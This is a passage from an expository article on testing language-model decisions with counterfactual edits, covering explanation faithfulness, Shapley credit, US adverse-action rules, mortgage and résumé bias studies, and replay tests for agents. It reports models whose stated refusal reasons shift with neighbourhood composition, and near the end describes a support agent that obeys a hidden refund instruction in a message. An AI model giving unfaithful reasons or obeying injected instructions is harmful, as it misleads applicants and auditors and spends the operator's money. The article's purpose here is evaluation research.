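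Pawar and colleagues tested eight models on two invented tasks, counting one model at four reasoning settings as four models. In one task, the models matched each of 100 clients, described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts. They also named the three facts that had influenced them most. In 57.6% of the adviser recommendations, at least one unnamed fact had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three named facts. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 58.1% of the recommendations.

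Those figures make the models' explanations look worse than they were. When 15 unnamed facts are compared with the weakest of three named facts, at least one will often score higher. The three named facts had an average necessity score of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed facts. The two tests also ranked the named facts differently, which is more useful for evaluators to know. In the adviser task, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

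The sufficiency test can wrongly count a fact as a sufficient reason. In the adviser task, the team replaced the other 17 facts with "[UNKNOWN]". A cautious lending agent might refuse any application with that many blanks, and every fact would then look like a sufficient reason for refusal. An evaluator can check for this by also running a version with every fact blank. The test also tries only one state of the other facts, but a sufficient reason must lead to the same decision whatever the other facts are.

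### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players in a game, gives overdetermined causes a share of the credit. To apply it here, start with a family that has no disqualifying facts and add its real problems one at a time. The fact whose arrival brings the refusal gets the credit, and the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Let v(S) be 1 if the family would get a refusal with only the problems in the set S, and 0 otherwise. The share of fact i is

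φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of facts, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty one. With two facts, each of the two terms has a weight of one half:

- Adding the assets to a clean file brings a refusal, so the difference is 1 − 0 = 1.
- Adding the assets to a file that already includes the home changes nothing, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

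The assets therefore get a share of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or one half. The home gets one half by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the whole refusal.

One half is a better answer than zero, but the family can't tell from it what to do. The assets would also get a share of one half under a rule that refuses only families with both problems, because adding them to a file with neither problem makes no difference, while adding them to a file with the home causes the refusal.

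| Rule | Correct the assets only | Correct the home only | Correct both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for either problem | Refuses | Refuses | Admits | ½ and ½ |
| Refuse only for both together | Admits | Admits | Admits | ½ and ½ |

The family must deal with both problems under the first rule, but dealing with either one is enough under the second. An evaluator who reports Shapley values, whether for facts in a file or for an agent's steps, should also report the decisions used to calculate them.

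### Explanations of decisions with known reasons

A language model's decisions do not come with a list of sufficient reasons, so an evaluator can rarely tell whether an explanation has left one out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) avoids this problem by using exact rules to make the decisions and language models only to explain them. Of the seven rule systems it covers, four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program can check every combination of facts under these rules, so it can list every sufficient reason for each refusal. The results show how well models explain decisions made by the rules, but not what drives the models' own decisions.

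Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. In one case, public housing rules barred a family both for its assets and for its home. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but it did not mention the home. If the family followed this explanation, reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused because of its home.

Arunkumar's analysis relies on a result from formal logic: changing a set of facts can reverse a refusal if and only if the set includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason. If the set misses a sufficient reason, that reason still guarantees the refusal. Otherwise, the unchanged facts no longer guarantee it, so some new values for the changed facts must lead to approval. The request itself must stay the same, because telling a student to apply for a different grant does not help her get this one.

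One true reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons. The exception was a set of access rules for a code repository, where the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so changing that fact removed them all. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not measure how many real applicants face several reasons at once.

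Evaluators usually check an explanation by asking whether its reasons are correct. Arunkumar measured how well such checks separate explanations that could lead to approval from those that could not, using the probability that a randomly chosen explanation of the first kind scores higher than one of the second. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the check looked for a true reason, the probability was 0.93 for refusals with a single reason, measured on smaller open models, and 0.49 for refusals with several reasons, measured across all 20 models.

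Language model judges did little better when Arunkumar asked them whether the stated reasons were true, scoring 0.56 to 0.62. Asking instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved helped only if the judge was capable enough to answer, with GPT-6 Luna scoring 0.97 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67.

The next table shows how often the explanations named facts that could reverse the refusal if changed. The smaller models have 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the five frontier models are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

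| Sufficient reasons | Smaller open models | Smaller open models, told to name every rule | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest working change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 |

On the refusals sampled for having several reasons, the frontier models' success rates ranged from 92% to 99%. The drop at four or more reasons is based on only 34 refusals, but it appears in every group of models. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate on those refusals from 76% to 93%, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76% to 78%.

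These figures overstate how often a person would receive advice that works, because an explanation counts as successful if some change to the facts it names would work, even if it never says which change. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller models to tell the person exactly what to change, and ran the rules on the result. The advice worked for 17% to 21% of explanations, although 25% to 34% had named the right facts. An explanation can also pass by naming every fact in the file, so the study separately reports how many of the named facts belonged to a real reason.

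### The reasons a lender must give

Leaving out a reason can be a legal problem for US lenders as well as a practical one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, also requires lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB (2022), the federal consumer finance regulator, confirmed in a press release that this requirement applies even when a lender relies on a complex algorithm.

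According to the official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If one factor led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

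That advice works well for a score to which many factors each contribute a little. It works less well when several reasons are each sufficient for a refusal, because a lender that stops at four reasons may omit a fifth that is enough by itself. The commentary partly prevents this, because it bars lenders that use credit scoring from omitting any principal reason.

The duty to give reasons has survived recent policy changes. The regulator withdrew its guidance on algorithms and refusal notices on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but that guidance only interpreted the regulation. In April 2026, the regulator amended the regulation itself. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three key changes, including the effective end of disparate impact claims under the Act, but none to the duty to give reasons. From 1 January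 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and to let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

A lender that lets a language model write the reasons for its loan decisions needs to know whether those reasons describe what the model considered. It also needs to know whether the reasons differ between groups of applicants, which a test of approvals alone cannot show.

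### When the refusal stays and the reasons change

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested language models' mortgage decisions and the reasons they gave for them. They began with real applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each one they wrote a second version with the details of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs in five states. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or refused each version and chose reasons for any refusal from nine standard codes.

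Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap, so an audit of decisions alone would have passed it.

Mistral-7B's reasons, however, depended heavily on the neighbourhood. Among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the White-neighbourhood version. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. The reported rates imply only about 78 such pairs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. "Other" is the least useful code because it gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

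Another model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history significantly more often for the minority-neighbourhood version in 7 of the 15 combinations. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model could not have chosen that code because of a fact about the applicant's credit.

An unchanged refusal is weak evidence that the neighbourhood had no influence, because an applicant's debt ratio alone may be enough for a refusal. This could easily happen here, since lenders had already refused every application in the sample. A reason code is only the model's own account, and a code that changes may have played no part in the decision. An evaluator could test for the neighbourhood's influence by lowering the debt ratio in both versions and comparing the decisions again. If a gap then appeared, the original debt ratio had been masking that influence.

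The neighbourhood edit changes two fields at once, the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and its minority share, so it can't separate their effects. Agarwal and colleagues accepted only matches within a 10% tolerance on income, so the minority share probably explains most of the gap, but a small, consistent difference in income could contribute. Editing each field separately would show whether it does.

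The prompt also states the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from an address or zip code. The team describes neighbourhood composition as a proxy for race, but the results show how the models respond to an explicit figure that a lender has little obvious reason to include, not what they would infer from an ordinary application. The team also acknowledges that the files lacked credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

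### Choosing which joint edits to run

Joint edits, which change two or more facts at once, directly address overdetermination, but the number of possible edits grows quickly. Even if each fact has only one alternative value, n facts allow n(n − 1)/2 pairwise edits and 2ⁿ − 1 edits in total.

| Facts in the file | Single edits | Pairs | Edits of up to four facts | All possible edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
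| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 385 | 1,023 |
| 18 | 18 | 153 | 4,047 | 262,143 |

The last row has as many facts as Pawar and colleagues' client profiles. Testing all the pairs would be feasible, but it would miss many of the hardest cases. In Arunkumar's refusals with four or more reasons, the smallest change that reversed the decision involved 4.5 facts on average.

An evaluator can find a working joint edit without trying them all:

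1. Edit each suspected fact alone. Any fact that flips the decision is necessary.
2. If none does, correct all the suspected facts together. If the refusal stands, either the edits were too small or something outside the list is enough for a refusal.
3. If the model now approves, restore the original facts one at a time. Leave a fact restored if the approval survives, and correct it again if the refusal returns. The facts that are still corrected at the end form a working joint edit.
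4. Go back to the fully corrected file and restore each problem alone. Any problem that brings back the refusal is a sufficient reason by itself.

For ten facts, this takes at most 31 edited versions. Suppose a lending agent refuses anyone with a high debt ratio, and also anyone who has both an employment gap and no co-signer. An application has all three problems, plus seven harmless facts that the evaluator also suspects. No single edit flips the decision, but changing all ten facts does. The evaluator then restores the original facts one at a time. Restoring the harmless facts makes no difference, and neither does restoring the gap, because the application now has a co-signer. Removing the co-signer brings back the refusal, and so does restoring the high debt ratio. The joint edit that flips the decision is therefore to lower the debt ratio and add a co-signer.

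If the evaluator had restored the lack of a co-signer before restoring the gap, the answer would have been a lower debt ratio and no gap. Both this answer and the original one are correct, so it is worth repeating the third step in a different order. The fourth step identifies the debt ratio as a sufficient reason but misses the combination of the gap and the missing co-signer, because neither is sufficient alone. An evaluator who suspects such a combination has to test it directly. The lender's written policy can suggest combinations to test, and so can the reasons the model gives, especially those that change between versions.

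The procedure assumes that correcting another problem never makes approval less likely. A language model might violate that assumption, for instance by treating a flawless application as suspicious. The third step would still find an edit that works, but part of that edit might be enough on its own.

Over repeated runs, a joint edit may raise the approval rate without flipping every decision. Suppose an agent approves an application in 10% of runs as submitted, 12% with the debt corrected, 13% with the gap corrected and 80% with both corrected. The single edits add 2 and 3 percentage points, while the joint edit adds 70. The remaining 65 points are the interaction between the two facts, which testing one fact at a time cannot detect. Because a joint edit changes more text than a single one, the evaluator should compare it with a baseline rewording that changes just as much.

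A joint edit can change the decision without showing the applicant how to achieve the same result in practice. In the housing case, the rule on home ownership exempts a family that is offering its home for sale, so the family could quickly remove that obstacle by putting its home on the market. But the money from the sale could keep its assets above the limit. Only a minimal intervention would show this, because it includes the consequences of each change.

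## Tests that build the causal model into the text

In a propagated edit, an evaluator changes one attribute in a text and also changes the details that attribute would have affected. Suppose a screening agent scores CVs as if it subtracted 6 points for each year of career gap and ignored gender. An evaluator takes a man's CV with a two-year gap and changes only the name and pronouns to a woman's. The score stays the same, so this isolated edit shows an effect of 0.

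The evaluator then assumes a causal model in which women have one more year of career gap than men on average, perhaps because they more often stop work to care for children. In that model, the same applicant would have had a three-year gap as a woman. The propagated edit, which makes both changes, lowers the CV's score by 6 points.

### What each number is for

The 0 is a fact about the agent that the evaluator can establish without a causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind, which tests only whether a hiring tool's own use of signals such as names changed a particular decision.

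The −6 combines a fact about the agent, its penalty for gaps, with an assumption about people. It bears on counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person get the same decision as she would have as a member of another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, A the protected attribute, X the other known facts and U the background factors. The left side uses the person's actual group a, and the right side uses another group a′ after the usual three steps of a counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule passes the test if it uses only facts that do not depend on A. In the assumed model the career gap depends on gender, so the screening agent fails the test even though it ignores gender.

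Ignoring an attribute can create the unfairness. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both race and colour avoids this, because it can account for the group's preference for red cars when it estimates aggression.

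The same correction would work for the screening agent. Adding 6 points to women's scores would offset the points they lose on average because of their longer gaps.

| Agent | Isolated edit, man to woman | Propagated edit, man to woman |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 6 points per gap year | 0 | −6 |
| Does the same, then adds 6 points for women | +6 | 0 |

Each agent passes one test and fails the other. An evaluator who wants identical CVs to get identical scores should prefer the top agent, and one who wants gender to make no difference to a person's prospects should prefer the bottom agent. An employer that used the bottom agent would be scoring men and women by different rules, which may itself be unlawful.

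### Effects along some paths but not others

An employer may have a good reason to consider career gaps, for example if skills in the field go out of date quickly. An evaluator can leave the path through career gaps out of the test by measuring a path-specific effect, which is the effect of an attribute along chosen paths only. Variables on the chosen paths take the values they would have in the other group, and the agent otherwise sees the original values. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that requiring no effect along all paths from the attribute to the decision is the same as counterfactual fairness. If the evaluator chooses only the direct path, the test is the same as the isolated edit.

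Suppose the agent also awards 2 points per year of experience, and an extra year of gap means a year less experience. The propagated edit now lowers the score by 8 points, 6 from the penalty for gaps and 2 from lost experience. If the employer may reward experience but has no good reason to penalise gaps, only the 6-point drop is objectionable. To measure it, the evaluator writes a CV with the longer gap and the original years of experience. For the dates to add up, the applicant must have started work earlier or be a year older, which can make the path harder to isolate in a believable CV than in a graph.

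Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied this idea to models that score résumés from 0 to 100. They divided the total effect of a change from group 0 to group 1 as follows, where Y is the score and M the facts that group membership affects:

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The team split the indirect effect into two parts. One runs through education and experience, which an employer might justify as business necessity. The other runs through names and addresses, which the team treated as illegitimate proxies. The team built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and estimated the effects statistically, without writing matched pairs of résumés.

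In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, significant direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and left a total effect near zero, so an auditor who checked only the total would have missed both.

Yu and colleagues' more common result, a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés did not state gender or race, is harder to interpret. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. But a model that sees only a résumé can respond only to what the résumé contains, so an analysis that accounted for every fact in it would find no direct effect. Yu and colleagues merged the values of variables with many categories before estimating the effects. If those variables included names, as seems likely, part of the "direct" effect is probably the effect of particular names.

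Someone also has to decide which paths are legitimate. Yu and colleagues present their division as one plausible choice. An employer who needs staff nearby, for example, might legitimately consider an address.

### How LIBERTy writes a second CV

It is easy to change a career gap by hand. A fuller causal model may change an applicant's education, experience and certificates together, and the text has to reflect all of it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, automated the process:

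1. Write a causal graph of the facts to appear in the text, which the team calls concepts, with an equation for each.
2. Draw the background factors at random and calculate the concepts, causes before effects.
3. Draw a persona, which supplies details such as a family anecdote, and a template, which is an outline taken from a real document. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concepts, persona and template, without seeing the graph.
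4. Set one concept to a new value, keep every background factor and recalculate whatever depends on that concept.
5. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values, with the same persona and template.

The CV dataset has eight concepts and a label for the applicant's quality. Two of the equations are:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + background factor

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + background factor

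A program rounds each result to the nearest permitted level. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. The example below applies the equations to a hypothetical applicant, a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44, with background factors chosen for illustration.

| Concept | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.2, so a bachelor's degree | 1.6, so a master's degree |
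| Experience | 0.9, so 6 to 10 years | 1.2, so 6 to 10 years |
| Certificates | 0.4, so none | 0.55, so yes |
| Quality | 0.4, so "not recommended" | 1.0, so "potential hire" |

In this graph, gender affects quality only through education. Being a man adds 0.4 of a level before rounding, so editing gender changes the education of at most about 40% of applicants. For everyone else, the propagated edit is the same as the isolated one.

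The team knows each applicant's background factors because it sampled them. An evaluator who starts from a real CV would have to infer them. For the applicant in the table, any education factor from −0.3 to 0.7 is consistent with a bachelor's degree, but only a factor of at least 0.3 gives the counterfactual man a master's. Under the team's bell curve for that factor, the chance that he has a master's is about 45%. Because the causal model does not imply a single counterfactual CV, the evaluator would need to write a version with each degree and weight the results by their probabilities.

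In the disease dataset, a model reads a simulated post on a medical forum and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The label is the cause in this dataset, because the disease determines seven symptoms. Two of them, light sensitivity and nasal congestion, also worsen headache. A propagated edit that removes light sensitivity may therefore ease the headache, but it does not change the disease. A model that diagnoses from symptoms should still change its answer in many cases, because it has lost evidence of migraine. Such a change is not an error, even though the true effect of the symptom on the disease is zero. A third dataset contains simulated interviews with nurses, and the model judges whether each nurse is likely to experience violence at work.

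### Concept effects and the restaurant reviews

Toker and colleagues use two measures of how a concept influences a model. Let f(X) be the probabilities the model gives to each label after reading text X. The average effect of changing concept C from c to c′, called the causal concept effect, is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual effect starts from one text x and keeps its background factors ε:

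ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)

The team measures the individual effect by subtracting the tested model's output for the original text from its output for the rewritten text. This measurement is exact only if the writing model always produces the same text from the same instructions. The team therefore ran GPT-4o at temperature zero, although this setting does not quite guarantee identical text on a hosted service.

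The individual measure comes from *CEBaB*, an earlier dataset by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022). They paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each aspect, and the majority label matched the intended change in 99% of edits.

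Readers rated a review 1.84 stars higher on average when the food it described was changed from bad to good, and the rating from a language model trained on the reviews rose by 1.90 stars. The same change to service raised readers' ratings by 0.98 stars and the model's by 1.42, so the model gave service too much weight. These edits were isolated, meaning that the editors held the other aspects fixed. Isolated edits suit a short review better than a CV, because good food does not cause good service in the way that education leads to experience.

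Both teams built their datasets to test methods that estimate concept effects without seeing the rewritten text. In CEBaB, most methods failed to beat a simple baseline that found another review with the desired ratings and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews. Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Their error score is 0 for a perfect estimate, and their order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies the larger of two effects.

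| Method | Average error | Average order score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a similar text in four other ways | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Have Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal activity (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The remaining method only ranks concepts across a whole dataset, and it did worst at that.

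The result for Gemini matters most to evaluators, because asking a language model to edit a document is the obvious shortcut to a propagated edit. On CEBaB, such edits had done better than matching, which Toker and colleagues attribute to the edits' resemblance to human ones. On LIBERTy, Gemini had to guess what else would change, and its guesses often disagreed with the equations. This counts less against Gemini than it appears to, since nobody could deduce from a woman's CV that the equations would give her a master's degree as a man. An evaluator working with real CVs would also have to guess what else would change.

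Explaining the causal roles to Gemini did not clearly help. The team used a prompt that named the concepts to hold fixed and those that might change, and calls it the best of four. But in the team's comparison, a prompt that listed every concept and warned that some might need adjusting had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order score (0.58 against 0.54). There was also an exception when GPT-4o judged the CVs, the case closest to real screening, where Gemini's edits had the lowest error of any method (0.43).

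### How strongly the models reacted

Toker and colleagues also measured each model's sensitivity to each concept. They added up the absolute changes in the model's probabilities for the three labels when the concept changed, so a score of 0.2 means that 10 percentage points of probability moved between labels. They then used the equations to calculate how the same change in the concept affects the true label, and compared that effect with the model's score.

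| Concept | True effect in the equations | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| CVs: race | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| CVs: age | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CVs: education | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Nurses: gender | 1.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Nurses: race | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Nurses: department | 1.23 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

The study concludes that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of developers' training to reduce bias. It tested only one proprietary model, GPT-4o, which is now old. GPT-4o reacted little to gender in the CV task, even though its instructions told it to use demographic as well as professional information. But it also reacted only half as much to education as the equations imply, and proportionally even less to certificates, and developers have no reason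 to train a model to ignore either. GPT-4o was given none of the training data, so it had no way to learn how much each concept counted in this invented world.

Race does not fit the conclusion well. Among the nurses, GPT-4o reacted to race more than any other model did, and by more than the true effect. But it may not have used race directly, because a nurse's race affects her department in that graph, and GPT-4o reacted strongly to departments. A propagated edit combines the direct effect of race with its effect through department, so the evaluator would also need to edit race alone to separate them.

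Llama's scores for the seven concepts in the nurse interviews all lie between 0.21 and 0.23. A model that reacted about equally to any rewriting of the text would produce this pattern, and the study has no baseline rewording to rule out this explanation. An evaluator could create such a baseline by giving the writing model the same facts in a different order.

A score close to the true effect means the model has learned the pattern in the data, including the advantage the equations give men, so it is not a sign of fairness either.

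### What the writing model adds

A propagated edit should change only the edited attribute and whatever depends on it in the causal graph, but GPT-4o rewrites the whole document. In one published pair of CVs, the applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, which in the graph can affect only volunteering. But the new CV also mentions leading teams and boosting brand visibility, which the original does not. It also drops a sentence about succeeding despite a poor background, which a recruiter might have admired. If a screener prefers the new CV, the evaluator cannot tell whether socioeconomic status caused the preference.

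The generated texts can also omit facts they were meant to include. Human checkers found all of the intended facts in the disease posts but only 84.7% in the CVs. The team suggests that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a CV doesn't convey the applicant's race, the test will understate the screener's reaction to race.

Additions are most harmful when they vary with the attribute being tested. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media portray women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. When ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them less experience, as Walsh reports for the University of California. An evaluator who asked it for "the same CV, but for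 a woman" could therefore receive a shorter career that was not specified by any causal model. LIBERTy avoids this error by stating age and experience in the instructions, but facts it does not list, such as leadership, can still change.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name on a résumé altered the summaries language models wrote and the scores that followed, mostly in extreme cases, even when the average gap between groups disappeared.

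*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) separates the choice of facts from the writing. Its system estimates how the facts are distributed in census data, removes the causal effects that the user rejects, and has the language model put the result into words. Evaluators should likewise take the facts from data or stated equations and leave only the wording to the model. Yu and colleagues went further and filled in their résumés by rule, which prevents a writing model from adding anything but omits the nuances of real careers.

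Some checks on generated counterfactuals take little work. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a measure of how often they violate known causal dependencies. Having a second model write the texts as well would show whether a result depends on how one model writes. This would be especially useful for LIBERTy's GPT-4o results, because GPT-4o both wrote the texts and judged them.

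### Running the test under two graphs

If the causal graph is wrong, writing the counterfactual text better will not correct it. LIBERTy's CV equations code Black applicants as 0, Hispanic applicants as 1, White applicants as 2 and Asian applicants as 3, which assumes that education changes by the same amount from each group to the next. The equations also assume that men have more education than women, although young women in the United States are now more likely than young men to have a degree. Toker and colleagues reply that their graphs need not match the real world because they are testing explanation methods on a known set of equations. This is a good defence of the benchmark, but it does not help an evaluator who wants to know how a real woman would have fared as a man.

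Reversing the gender term changes the answer for the applicant in the earlier table. If she were a man, her education value would be 0.8 instead of 1.6, and 0.8 still rounds to a bachelor's degree. She would gain no certificate and remain "not recommended". Her CV fits both versions of the equation equally well. As with recourse, better data on outcomes may not show which version is correct.

An evaluator can at least test how much the result depends on the choice of causal graph. In one plausible graph for the screening agent, being a woman adds a year to an applicant's career gap. In another, parenthood lengthens gaps equally for both sexes, so gender has no effect on gaps among these applicants. The table also includes a different agent, which ignores gaps and subtracts 6 points from every woman's score.

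| Agent | Isolated edit | Propagated, women have an extra year | Propagated, no difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 6 points per gap year | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Subtracts 6 points for women | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The two agents look identical under the graph with the extra year. Running both graphs shows that the result for the agent that penalises gaps depends entirely on the assumption about careers, while the assumption doesn't affect the other agent's result.

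The evaluator can also report the measured part of the effect separately. If g is the extra gap in years that women have on average, the effect for the agent that penalises gaps is −6 × g points. The evaluator gets the 6 from testing the agent but has to take g from research on careers. A reader who thinks the true difference is six months can calculate an effect of −3 points. If an employer tolerates an effect of up to 2 points, the agent passes only if g is at most a third of a year.

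Real language models are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. They may penalise the third year of a gap more than the second, or penalise the same gap more on a woman's CV. Comparing four CVs, a man's and a woman's with a two-year gap and the same pair with a three-year gap, would show whether the penalty differs by gender. Testing more gap lengths would show whether the penalty is the same for each additional year.

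*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, NIPS 2017) formally requires the use of several graphs, because nobody can fully validate a single causal model. A NIPS reviewer summarised the paper's approach as keeping violations of fairness below a threshold under every plausible model. The screening agent would fail with a threshold of 2 points, since one plausible graph gives −6.

The requirement is only as good as the list of graphs, and people who doubt that gender can be a cause at all would reject every graph listed. Graphs can also give the same result because they share a mistake. In LIBERTy's CV graph, gender affects experience only through education, so the graph leaves out career breaks for childcare. A second graph that changed only the education equation would leave them out too, and agreement between the two results would not show how a screener treats women who have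 taken such breaks.

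## Edits in agents that act over several steps

A propagated edit to a CV rests on assumptions about people's careers, which an evaluator cannot test by running a model. When an agent looks things up before it decides, some of the consequences of an edit happen in software, and the evaluator can run that software and observe them. Suppose a lending agent reads an application, searches public records for the applicant's name, reads the results, and approves or refuses the loan. Changing the name can affect the decision along two paths:

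- name → query → records → decision
- name → decision

Few bias tests cover the steps an agent takes through the records. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested four models on hiring, lending and triage with increasingly agent-like instructions, but every test was a single call to the model. In the most agent-like version, the model could ask for one more piece of information, but it received nothing and had to decide anyway. The benchmark therefore cannot test what happens when a tool returns different information about different people. The few group differences that remained after statistical correction were all in hiring, where candidates with names that signalled a White man scored slightly lower than the rest. *DUCX* (2026) studies chest X-ray agents that call working tools, comparing their logs across groups of patients. But the groups contain different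 patients with different X-rays, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of group membership as an edit would.

### How much of the effect runs through the records

Suppose the evaluator runs the lending agent on an application from Emily Baker and saves every tool result, then submits the same application with the name changed to Lakisha Baker. In a replay test, the agent receives the results saved from Emily's run. The name change can't affect the decision through the records, so the test estimates a direct effect. In a fresh run, the agent makes its own searches and reads the results, so the test estimates the total effect. The table gives invented approval rates over many runs.

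| Name on the application | Records from the search for Emily | Records from the search for Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 70% | 64% |
| Lakisha | 67% | 58% |

The replay test compares 70% with 67%, a gap of 3 points, while the fresh run compares 70% with 58%, a gap of 12 points. The other 9 points come from differences in the records, perhaps because a search for Lakisha Baker returns a court judgment against someone else with that name. A lender that knew only the total might try to retrain the model, even though fixing most of the gap requires a search that also checks dates of birth.

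The direct effect depends on which records the evaluator holds fixed. If both versions use the records from Lakisha's search, the gap is 6 points instead of 3, because this agent treats a court judgment more harshly under her name. The evaluator has to run all four combinations of name and records to see this.

A replay can also create an inconsistent file. The saved records mention Emily, so the agent may refuse Lakisha because the names don't match. Changing the name in the records solves that problem, but if the agent makes a search that it did not make in Emily's case, there is no saved result to return. The evaluator could keep the queries the same as well, but the agent would then see a history of searches that it might never have made in Lakisha's case.

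Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that when an agent changes its surroundings, editing its history while holding the world fixed measures only the effect of what the agent sees. If the lending agent has already frozen an account because of a court record, deleting the record from its history leaves the account frozen. To measure the record's total effect, the evaluator has to restart the agent from a point before it found the record.

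*Bias in the Tails* gives a real example of an effect that runs only through an intermediate step, in this case a summary of a résumé. The summaries almost never included the applicant's name, so when a second model scored applicants from a summary, the name could affect the score only through the wording. When the scoring models read only the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job instead of the résumé, the average gaps between groups nearly disappeared, but changing the name flipped more decisions. At a pass mark of 6 out of 10, the share of name pairs with different decisions rose from 5.6% to 8.8% with one scoring model and from 2.9% to 10.2% with the other.

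Name changes may explain only part of that instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the sentence's tone, rerunning the summary with the same name also did so.

### Causal Agent Replay

An evaluator can compare two paths directly, but a longer run may contain dozens of steps, any of which could have led to the refusal. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source program that looks for the decisive step by changing steps and rerunning the agent. The paper's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

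Shah writes a run as a structural causal model:

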